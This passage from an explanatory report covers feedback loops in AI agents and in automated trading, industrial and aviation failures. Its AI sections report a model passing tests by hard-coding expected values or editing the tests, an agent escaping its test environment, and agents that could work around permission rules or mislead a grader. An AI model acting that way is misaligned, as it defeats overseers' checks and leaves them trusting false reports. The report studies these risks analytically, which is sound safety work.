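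When *n* is above 1, the sum has no limit and a chain can run away, though it may also die out early by chance. With the same kind of random variation and *n* = 1.1, about 82% of chains end by themselves. A tester who started five chains would have a 38% chance of seeing all five stop, and might well conclude that the loop was safe. For the two holiday auto-responders, *n* is exactly 1 with no variation, so their exchange won't end by chance.

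The number *n* depends on the setup of the loop as well as on the model. If the owner adds a second testing agent that watches the same code, *n* may rise even though the fixing agent is unchanged. The formula also holds *n* constant, which is doubtful because *n* could fall as the agents run out of bugs, or rise as hurried fixes make the code harder to understand. A fixed cap on the number of fixes would end the chain whatever the value of *n*, though some bugs might still be open.

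### Errors and repairs

The best-known calculation about long runs shows how errors accumulate. If each step of a task is right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 steps it is below 1%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and others have applied this reasoning to tokens to argue that language models are bound to go wrong in long outputs.

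Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that errors in a model's output are neither uniform nor independent. They cite evidence that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and argue that most errors that matter occur at these tokens. They add that models often correct themselves later in the same output.

But uneven error rates alone don't defeat the argument. If nine tokens out of a hundred carry all the errors and the average rate is still 1%, each of the nine goes wrong about 11% of the time, and only 35% of outputs are free of errors, slightly fewer than if the errors were spread evenly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a better result by assuming that key tokens make up a smaller share of longer outputs, or that their number eventually stops growing. They call their model a synthesis and haven't fitted it to data from a single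 benchmark. The model also concerns tokens, and they leave extending it to an agent's steps for future work.

Self-correction is a stronger objection, because a run that contains an error may still end well. In the auth.ts example, the agent started with failing tests and finished with passing ones. Suppose at each step a correct run goes wrong with probability 1% and a run in error gets repaired with probability *r*. In the long run, as many runs enter the error state as leave it. If *p* is the share of runs in error, then 0.01 × (1 − *p*) = *r* × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.01/(0.01 + *r*).

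| Chance of repair per step | In error after 100 steps | In error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| None | 63% | 100% |

Without repair, 63% of runs are in error after 100 steps, as the bottom row shows, which leaves the familiar 37% without an error. With a 20% chance of repair, about 63% of runs still go wrong at some point, but 95% are in order at any moment.

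These probabilities are invented, and they may not stay constant in a real loop. If a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, the error rate rises during a run. If it builds on a mistake, repair gets harder with every step. Some errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person, can't be repaired, and the bottom row applies to them however good the tests are. The share of time in error is also a poor measure of harm, since being wrong 5% of the time may be fine for a draft but unacceptable for a payment system.

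The same model, with the same 1% error rate, can be in error 5% of the time in one loop and half the time in another. Good tests that run after every edit might account for the whole difference. A loop can be unsafe even though its parts passed every test, but it can also be more dependable than the model inside it, because feedback exposes mistakes that a single call would have left in place. The outcome depends on the gain, the delay, the number of further actions that each action sets off, and the rates of error and repair. Someone has to measure these with the loop running.

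## The case that a loop turns a model into an agent with goals

On the third view of agent loops, a loop that reaches its target is a greater concern than one that keeps missing it, as a heating unit with late readings does. A system that receives the results of its own actions can adjust what it does until it brings about some outcome, which may not be the one its owner intended.

### Worley's argument against closed loops

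Gordon Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024), a short forum post, applies the vocabulary of control engineering to AI. The argument has five steps:

1. An open-loop system carries out a plan but can't change the plan in light of the results. Its designers can make it very good at a task, but it does no optimising of its own.
2. If it is to get better, something outside it, such as a person, has to make it better.
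3. A closed-loop system can observe how well its actions work and change its behaviour accordingly.
4. A person who has to make each improvement can judge whether it is a good idea. A closed-loop system may improve without giving anyone that opportunity.
5. Open-loop AI is therefore less likely to threaten humanity's existence.

Worley's example is a machine that makes paperclips. In an open loop, it runs the same way however few paperclips it makes, until an engineer adjusts it. In a closed loop, it can detect the shortfall and adjust itself, if its designers gave it circuits for doing so. A thermostat also runs in a closed loop, but it follows the same rule all winter and never gets better at heating the room. A language model in a loop is somewhere between the two. Its weights stay fixed, so it gains no lasting skill, but it can drop an approach that failed and try one that no programmer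 wrote down.

Worley proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems that have no person in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses that this would make people perhaps 20% safer, but admits several problems, including that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. For example, a language model turns text into text, and a command line turns commands into results. Neither corrects itself, but a scaffold that connects them produces the agent that repaired auth.ts.

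Another problem is that a closed-loop system can be mistaken for an open-loop one. Worley says that a system may look open at one level of description and be closed at another. For example, a language model may never change its weights but still adjust its behaviour through memory and context. This accurately describes today's agents, and an inspector who checked only the weights would misclassify them. Worley also claims that a closed-loop AI could pose as open-loop until it had optimised so far towards its target that nobody could control it. Worley gives no example and doesn't explain how this would happen, so it remains a conjecture.

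When a reader asked whether a model without memory counts as open-loop, Worley answered "in a sense, yes", and added that some systems are more closed than others because they get more information back and use more of it. A moratorium would therefore have to set a cutoff for how closed a system can be.

### Feedback with a score

Reynolds, who had pointed to industrial controllers as a counterexample, also wanted to amend Worley's definition. For Reynolds, a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the output against some objective returns to the input. A language model that only receives its own text back is autoregressive, meaning that it computes each output from earlier ones. Engineers usually define a closed loop more broadly, so Reynolds's condition works better as a test of which closed loops can steer toward an objective. The two holiday auto-responders fail this test because neither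 program scores the messages against anything, so their exchange continues without moving toward a goal.

Robotics researchers make a similar distinction. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot that performs many steps without comparing expected and observed outcomes is only generating actions in an open loop.

Many modern scaffolds do supply an evaluation. In the auth.ts example, the programmer's request sets the objective and the test report provides the score. Other products make the evaluation explicit. In Claude Code's goal-based loops, according to Anthropic's documentation, the second model that checks the user's condition returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent uses the reason to guide its next turn. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes much the same design for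 its agent Hermes and credits the idea to OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a version where the developer writes a list of criteria and a grader with a separate context scores the agent's work on each one.

| Loop | What returns to the input | Objective behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Two holiday auto-responders | The other program's notice | None |
| A model that continues its own story | The story so far | None |
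| The auth.ts agent | Test results | No failing tests |
| Claude Code with a goal | A verdict and a reason | The user's condition |
| An agent with a grader | A list of passed and failed criteria | The developer's criteria |

Reynolds's amendment therefore excludes some loops but not the ones that companies now sell for long tasks. It also exposes a weakness in those loops, which is that they steer the agent towards a high score whether or not it has done the task. In Claude Code, the model that checks whether a goal has been met can't run commands or open files. It judges only what the agent has put into the conversation, so it could accept a misleading report in place of working code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests by returning the expected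 values directly or by altering the tests.

### Why people close the loop

A moratorium like Worley's would have to withstand two pressures that Gwern describes. The first is economic and follows from Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. As models get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing it speeds up the work more. Suppose each step takes the model 10 seconds and a person 50 seconds to approve. Removing the person makes the work six times as fast. If a new model needs only one second, a step with approval still takes 51 seconds, and removing the person makes the work 51 times as fast.

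The person may also stop contributing anything. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they mainly picked from the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 their mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. Chess favours Gwern's argument, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A programmer who rejects an edit because it isn't what she meant supplies information that a faster model doesn't have.

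The second pressure is that acting produces better answers. A program that can act can collect the data it most needs instead of relying on what it was given. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance, not safety.

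Some commercial evidence suggests that feedback improves results. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents with the grader succeeded more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. But Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include a network's choices about which part of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute. Much of his evidence concerns such internal choices. A model can make them while only answering questions, so this evidence doesn't show that good answers require access to a command line.

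Both pressures explain why companies build loops, but not what a looped system will pursue. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, suggests one connection between the two. The best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and the AI itself is one of them. A tool asked for the cheapest way to run a help desk might well recommend letting it answer the customers, though somebody would still have to accept the recommendation.

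### The search behind the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky had reviewed, doubted that keeping a person between the plan and the action would help as much as Karnofsky hoped. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he argues that the planner already steers the outcome through the way it searches for a plan. No program can check every possible plan for a hard problem, so the plan it finds depends on its search method as well as on the stated goal, and the user may be unable to check that plan. For example, if a chess computer such as Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

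The program can also go wrong in choosing what to tell the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program, which its designers score on the accuracy of its predictions, replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. The program only displayed text, but the patient's reaction closed the loop. A planner that predicts how people will respond to its answers, and ranks the answers by what happens next, makes those people part of its plan.

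Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he conceded that he hadn't got far in stating precisely what is gained by having a person approve. His reply is about a planner that explicitly ranks outcomes, like the one Karnofsky had sketched in code for Tallinn. A language model doesn't necessarily contain such a planner.

The more recent *Aren't AIs just tools?* emphasizes training. It argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, because longer tasks demand more initiative. If so, the loop gives an already goal-directed model the means to act rather than creating the goal. Testers who examine the model alone might find a drive that came from training, but not a goal that exists only in a condition a user later types into the scaffold.

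### A loop through the training data

Feedback could also push the world in some direction even when no user or planner has set a goal. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) start from the idea that a language model is a simulator that has learned to generate whatever text plausibly comes next. They compare it with the brain as described by active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. It can do this by revising the prediction or by changing the world to fit. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can conclude that the room is cold or turn on the heater.

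Training revises a language model's predictions, but Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the model's outputs also end up in the text from which later models learn. Suppose a model produces a very good explanation of a formula. Many users learn it, and some repeat it in articles. The next model trains on those articles, and if it has or discovers the same way of explaining the formula, training reinforces it. This moves the world's text towards the model's predictions, and Kulveit and Hadshar stress that none of it requires the model to want anything.

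In 2023 this loop was slow because developers trained a new model only about once a year. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) list three ways to tighten it: training on web pages that contain earlier models' outputs, fine-tuning on users' conversations, and learning continuously from every exchange. They expect commercial incentives to push developers to tighten the loop, and predict that this will make models more agentic and more self-aware. They compare the model to a person watching dozens of security-camera feeds, who can find out which figure is her by waving a hand.

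Kulveit and Hadshar are confident that a model's outputs affect the world, moderately confident that the loop will close, and call its consequences speculative. The third view depends on those consequences, and the mechanism for them looks weak. Training on a fixed set of texts rewards a model for predicting them, regardless of who caused them to be written. A way of explaining a formula survives if it spreads and the next model picks it up, much as a catchy phrase survives among people, but this falls short of pursuing an outcome.

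It also differs from the loop around auth.ts, where the results enter the context and the weights stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues count learning from the context as only a minimal version of their loop. Their argument applies more directly if a company trains its next model on records of agents' runs and rewards actions that led to success.

### Limits as obstacles

These arguments differ on where the goal comes from, but in the more worrying cases the resulting behaviour is the same. The system keeps moving towards an outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat does this in a small way, since it runs the heater longer if someone opens a window, but it can only switch the heater on or off. An agent with a command line has many more options, and some may change its own tests, permissions or budget.

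The third view and the systems-safety view predict different behavior when a rule gets in an agent's way. Suppose an agent needs a file from the internet and a rule blocks its access to the network. If only the interaction of parts is at fault, the agent should not try to get around the rule. It might repeat the blocked command until its budget runs out, but it would stay off the network, just as an auto-responder silenced by the seven-day rule doesn't look for another address to write from. If the loop pursues an outcome, the agent should sometimes look for a way around the rule, such as using another program that has network access or editing the file that contains the rule.

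A single case can mislead, because an agent that is blocked from a file and uses a permitted copy is doing its job, and one that tries hundreds of commands may get past a limit by luck. A fairer test would run the same agent under the same limit in two versions of a task, with the limit blocking the goal in only one of them. An agent pursuing an outcome should breach the limit more often in that version, sometimes through several steps that make sense only together. An agent acting blindly would have no reason to show this difference, once the testers have adjusted for how often each run encounters the limit. More breaches where the limit blocks the goal wouldn't prove that the model itself has aims, because it could be continuing a story in which the hero gets past the guards, but the limit would have failed in either case.

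The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like the pursuit of a goal. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agent escaped its test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Which view is right also affects where to put a limit. A developer who uses Anthropic's grader sets the maximum number of rounds in the software, three by default and 20 at most. A user who sets a goal in Claude Code can write "or stop after 20 turns" into the condition. The agent then reports its own progress towards the 20 turns, and the second model judges from the conversation whether to stop. If loops only run away, either limit should work, apart from the occasional miscount. If they pursue outcomes, the written limit is weaker, because the agent helps produce the evidence the second model uses to decide when to stop it.

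## Automated trading: the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Trading programs can do enormous damage within minutes without having goals of their own. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, according to *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares in 45 minutes. The programs that the official account of the Flash Crash focuses on worked as designed, but one of Knight's programs had a fault that a simple test would have exposed.

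### A program that sold a share of the volume

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's central passages.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index. Selling them makes a profit if the index then drops, so the sale would protect the company against losses on the shares it owned.

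A program set the pace of selling, targeting 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are many buyers, because the seller can then sell more without pushing the price down.

On the three previous days, about 2.4 million E-minis a day had changed hands in the 405 minutes that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace the program would have sold some 530 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to finish. In fact it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, which is five times as fast. The official explanation is a loop:

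1. The program sells contracts, and some of the buyers are high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade constantly but hold very little at any time.
2. These traders soon hold as much as they want and sell the contracts on, often to one another.
3. Each resale adds to the trading volume, although no new investor has bought anything.
4. The program measures the higher volume and sells faster.

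Traders call the resales in this loop a "hot potato" effect. Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, argues in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the resales sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

A small model shows when such a loop runs away. Let V(t) be the volume in minute t and B the volume there would be without the program. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then

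V(t) = B + 0.09·*m*·V(t−1)

The volume settles at 1.8 times B if *m* is 5 and at ten times B if *m* is 10. If *m* is above about 11, the volume grows without limit. The product 0.09·*m* corresponds to the number of follow-up fixes per fix in the bug-fixing example. Resales alone would explain a fivefold rise in volume if *m* were about 9, but the market was turbulent for other reasons, so *m* was probably lower. The value of *m* depends on the other traders, and the fund company could not control or observe it.

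The program responded only to trading volume. It had no information about the price or the number of waiting buy orders, and volume was high while both collapsed. The E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By then, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

### Five seconds without trades

| Time in New York | Event |
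|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its price before the crash |
| 3:08 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

The pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade. It is meant to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next one. If a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange halts trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

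The pause can have done little to slow the fund company's program directly, because the program based its selling on a whole minute of volume, and five seconds is a twelfth of that. It still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it kept selling them under the same rule as the price recovered. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed, which journalists and researchers later identified as the seller, defends itself by pointing out that the E-mini rallied during its trade. If the pause did end the fall, it must have worked through the other traders, who had five seconds to enter buy orders without the price moving away from them.

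The pause also covered only one market. Accenture's shares were still at $39.98 at 2:46, after the E-mini had begun to recover. Three minutes later they traded at one cent, and a minute after that at $39.51. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' stop orders, which are about as simple as reactive components can be and executed as instructed even when the only available price was absurd.

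Aldrich and colleagues question whether the pause caused the recovery. Normally, orders for shares in a fund that tracks the same index respond to a change in the E-mini's price within about eight milliseconds. They found no such response for several minutes after the pause, while both markets were recovering. They also found that reports of trades in the fund were increasingly delayed, starting at about the same time as the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders had withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and came back when the label explained the discrepancy. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. The order of events in a single crash can't establish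 what caused the recovery.

### The dispute over the cause

Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts from their trading on the three previous days, and compared how their holdings moved with the price, second by second, before and during the crash. The relationship did not change. Even on ordinary days, these accounts tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. If they had bought everything the program sold, at its average pace they would have reached that limit in a minute and a half. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further.

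This shows that the high-frequency traders didn't malfunction or panic, but they may still have made the crash worse. Behaviour that is harmless on Monday can be harmful on Thursday if a very large seller has entered the market by then. Because prices and holdings affect each other, Kirilenko and colleagues don't draw conclusions about cause from their comparison. Their study also doesn't independently support the official account, which relied partly on an early version of the study.

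Others doubt that the fund company's sale mattered so much. The market data firm Nanex objected that the program only sold to buyers who came to it. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports Nanex's argument that such a seller adds to the supply of available trades and doesn't push the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen had the company's own trading data and found that only half of its sell orders waited for a buyer. The other half took the best price available at that moment, so Nanex's objection seems to hold for about half of the orders.

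*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers another explanation. Firms called arbitrageurs usually keep the E-mini in line with the index fund by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which connects a seller in Chicago with buyers in New York. According to the paper, this link broke about a minute before the pause, so the fund company could sell only to the few buyers left in its own market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the poor prices cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and calls it a victim of the crash. He adds that the true cause remains unknown, and in the paper he and Menkveld claim only "suggestive evidence".

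Five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to it by spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders see more supply or demand than there is. According to the CFTC's complaint (2015), Sarao's program typically kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the market at once, each at a different price. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted by Themis Trading, his offers made up 20 to 29% of all waiting sell orders during a cycle that ended at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steep fall. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the official report on the crash, told Treasury & Risk for *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that investigators had records of every order but didn't look for spoofing.

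In 2016, Sarao admitted that he had manipulated the price that day and added to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts the penalties at more than $38 million. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). His admission of manipulating prices was not an admission that he caused the crash. The CFTC (2016) lists at least 12 days on which he successfully manipulated the E-mini, and the Flash Crash happened on only one of them.

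Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation against Sarao with data from 34 trading days. They measured how the balance of waiting orders related to the price change over the next five seconds. Adding 2,400 sell contracts at the price levels Sarao typically used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, more than 30,000 times as much. Their estimate averages over mostly ordinary days, so the effect may have been larger in a market close to breaking. They also can't rule out that some programs reacted to Sarao's orders and drove other traders away. Still, so large a difference is hard to explain in either way, and they consider the official explanation, a large sale carried out badly in an unsettled market, consistent with the data.

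That explanation has the best support, though it isn't proven. Neither it nor the broken link between the markets requires any program to have malfunctioned. The late trade reports would be a fault in the data that traders received, not in the programs that acted on it. Sarao's orders were deliberately false information, and other people's programs could not detect that it was false.

### An old function on the eighth server

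Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS program took customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a series of decisions, the earliest of them nine years old:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
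- In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg how many shares of a parent order it had already traded. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
- From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

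When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg sent child orders, which the exchanges carried out, but without the counter it had no signal to stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to SMARS.

Power Peg responded to orders with the flag set, but it lacked a count of the shares already traded. The Flash Crash program's designers had never included price as an input, whereas Knight's engineers had included the share count and later disconnected it. The count had provided both the loop's feedback and its stop condition, so Power Peg then ran without either.

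SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, or about 19,000 trades per order, and traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in 74 others. These unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, and Knight lost over $460 million getting rid of them. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

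Like the two holiday auto-responders, the eighth server repeated itself but was not strictly a runaway, because the problem grew only when people tried to repair it.

### Unread emails and a harmful repair

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The same installation mistake had caused these emails. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived.

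Once trading began, senior employees noticed a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, too soon for anyone watching to react. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alarm, and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build a better control, since one of its trading groups had certain strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

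The technology team then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had worked. That left Power Peg on those servers too, and further parent orders activated it there.

Reverting to the previous version is a sensible response to trouble on the first day of new software, and this report suggested it earlier as the fail-safe for the auth.ts agent. It failed at Knight because the previous version was safe only while no order carried the flag, and by then customers' orders did. In Leveson's terms, the team had an inaccurate process model. Their intervention created its own feedback loop, since the repair they made in response to the harm caused more of it.

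SMARS had no procedure for halting when it behaved abnormally, so the trading went on until Knight stopped sending the orders. The SEC didn't explain in its order how Knight finally did this, but it said that employees had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

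### What tests could have found

Testing the parts separately would have had very different results in the two cases. A tester at Knight could have given Power Peg an order for 100 shares and checked whether it stopped at 100. The SEC concludes that such a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and that a second review of the 2012 installation could have prevented the event. Neither check requires an understanding of the stock market, but someone has to remember that the old code is still there.

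The fund company's program would have passed the equivalent test. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would have sold 900, as its owner wanted. To find the danger, a tester would have had to run it alongside other traders' programs in a market with few buyers. Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulation of this kind, with two high-frequency traders and a third participant representing everyone else. In their model, the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. Testing the sell program alone would not reveal this ratio, because it is a property of the market. A realistic simulation would also need the other firms' trading programs, which Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts can't access even after the event.

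Knight's faulty part was harmless for years and became dangerous only when one person reused the flag and another missed a server. Its managers had reviewed their safeguards in 2011, when the new rule took effect. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the existing controls, confirmed that each one worked as intended, and concluded that the whole system complied. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, another Knight system used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

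## Process control and infrastructure: Buncefield, the 737 MAX, the Iberian blackout and the AWS outage

Knight's eighth server kept trading because it had lost the count that should have stopped it. A missing signal can also cause harm by keeping a machine from acting. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London because two devices that should have reacted to the rising level did nothing. In three later failures, on the Boeing 737 MAX, in the Spanish power grid and at Amazon's cloud computing business, the automation acted and made things worse.

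### A gauge that stopped moving

Tank 912 at Buncefield could hold 6 million litres, and an automatic gauge showed its level on a screen in the control room. *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority (the British regulators for such sites), describes what happened after a pipeline began filling the tank with petrol at 6:50 on Saturday evening.

At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stayed constant while the real one rose. The system's three high-level alarms all used the same gauge reading, so none of them could sound. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and it formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the cloud and told the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 40 people were hurt. Nobody died,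 partly because the industrial estate next door was nearly empty early on a Sunday.

A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the pipeline's valves whatever the gauge showed. If the petrol rose too far, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight and trip the switch. Technicians could test the switch by raising a lever. The lever also had a lower position, for tanks where the same switch detects low levels. On Tank 912 that position served no purpose and disabled the switch. The supplier intended a padlock to keep the lever horizontal, but the installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. A technician could therefore test the switch successfully and then leave it disabled.

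The alarms and the switch were reactive components, so without a signal they did nothing, just as on an ordinary night. A supervisor could not tell from their silence whether the tank had room or the gauge had failed. Doing nothing until prompted therefore does not make a component safe when people depend on it to act, because the danger is that it will fail to act.

One remedy is to treat the absence of an expected change as a warning. The level in a tank that is receiving fuel should rise, so a constant reading suggests a fault. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. A paper from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that the installed version already had a function for detecting unexpected movements, but that it was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912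 that night. The supervisors also sometimes set a small alarm clock to remind them that a tank was nearly full. The clock would ring even if the gauge was stuck, but to set it they needed to know how fast the fuel was arriving. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and the operations manager never learned how often this happened. Unlike the cases of the ferries and the anti-theft devices, this accident involved faulty parts. It also shows how two weak safeguards can each make fixing the other seem less urgent. The less the staff could trust the gauge, the more they relied on the switch, but the switch was often out of action, which made them more dependent on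 the gauge.

The stuck gauge triggered the accident by cutting the feedback path from the level to the valves, so filling continued in an open loop. People had two hours and 32 minutes to act before the tank overflowed, and another 24 minutes before the explosion. At 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1.4 million litres flowed in before the overflow, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. Even a supervisor who had noticed would have had trouble stopping the flow, because nobody had ever connected the red stop button on the screen. The remaining options were to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on the neighbouring site. The fire burned for five days. The supplier later added a pin that keeps the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

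### Nose down, then nose down again

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a wrong reading caused too much action. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when it was already flying steeply. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, adds that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

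MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps up. Its main input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. When the angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Once the angle fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. With a good sensor, this was a closed loop with a sensible stop condition.

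The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 20 degrees too high. Lowering the nose never brought the reading below the threshold that should have ended the correction.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using them also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS began a new nose-down movement without accounting for its earlier ones. Boeing had assumed that pilots who used the switches would fully return the stabiliser to a balanced position. With a faulty sensor, the pilots' correction became part of the loop because it allowed MCAS to activate again.

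At low speed one activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. Suppose each activation moves it by *a* degrees and the pilots then take back *c* degrees. After *n* rounds the stabiliser has moved

*n* × (*a* − *c*)

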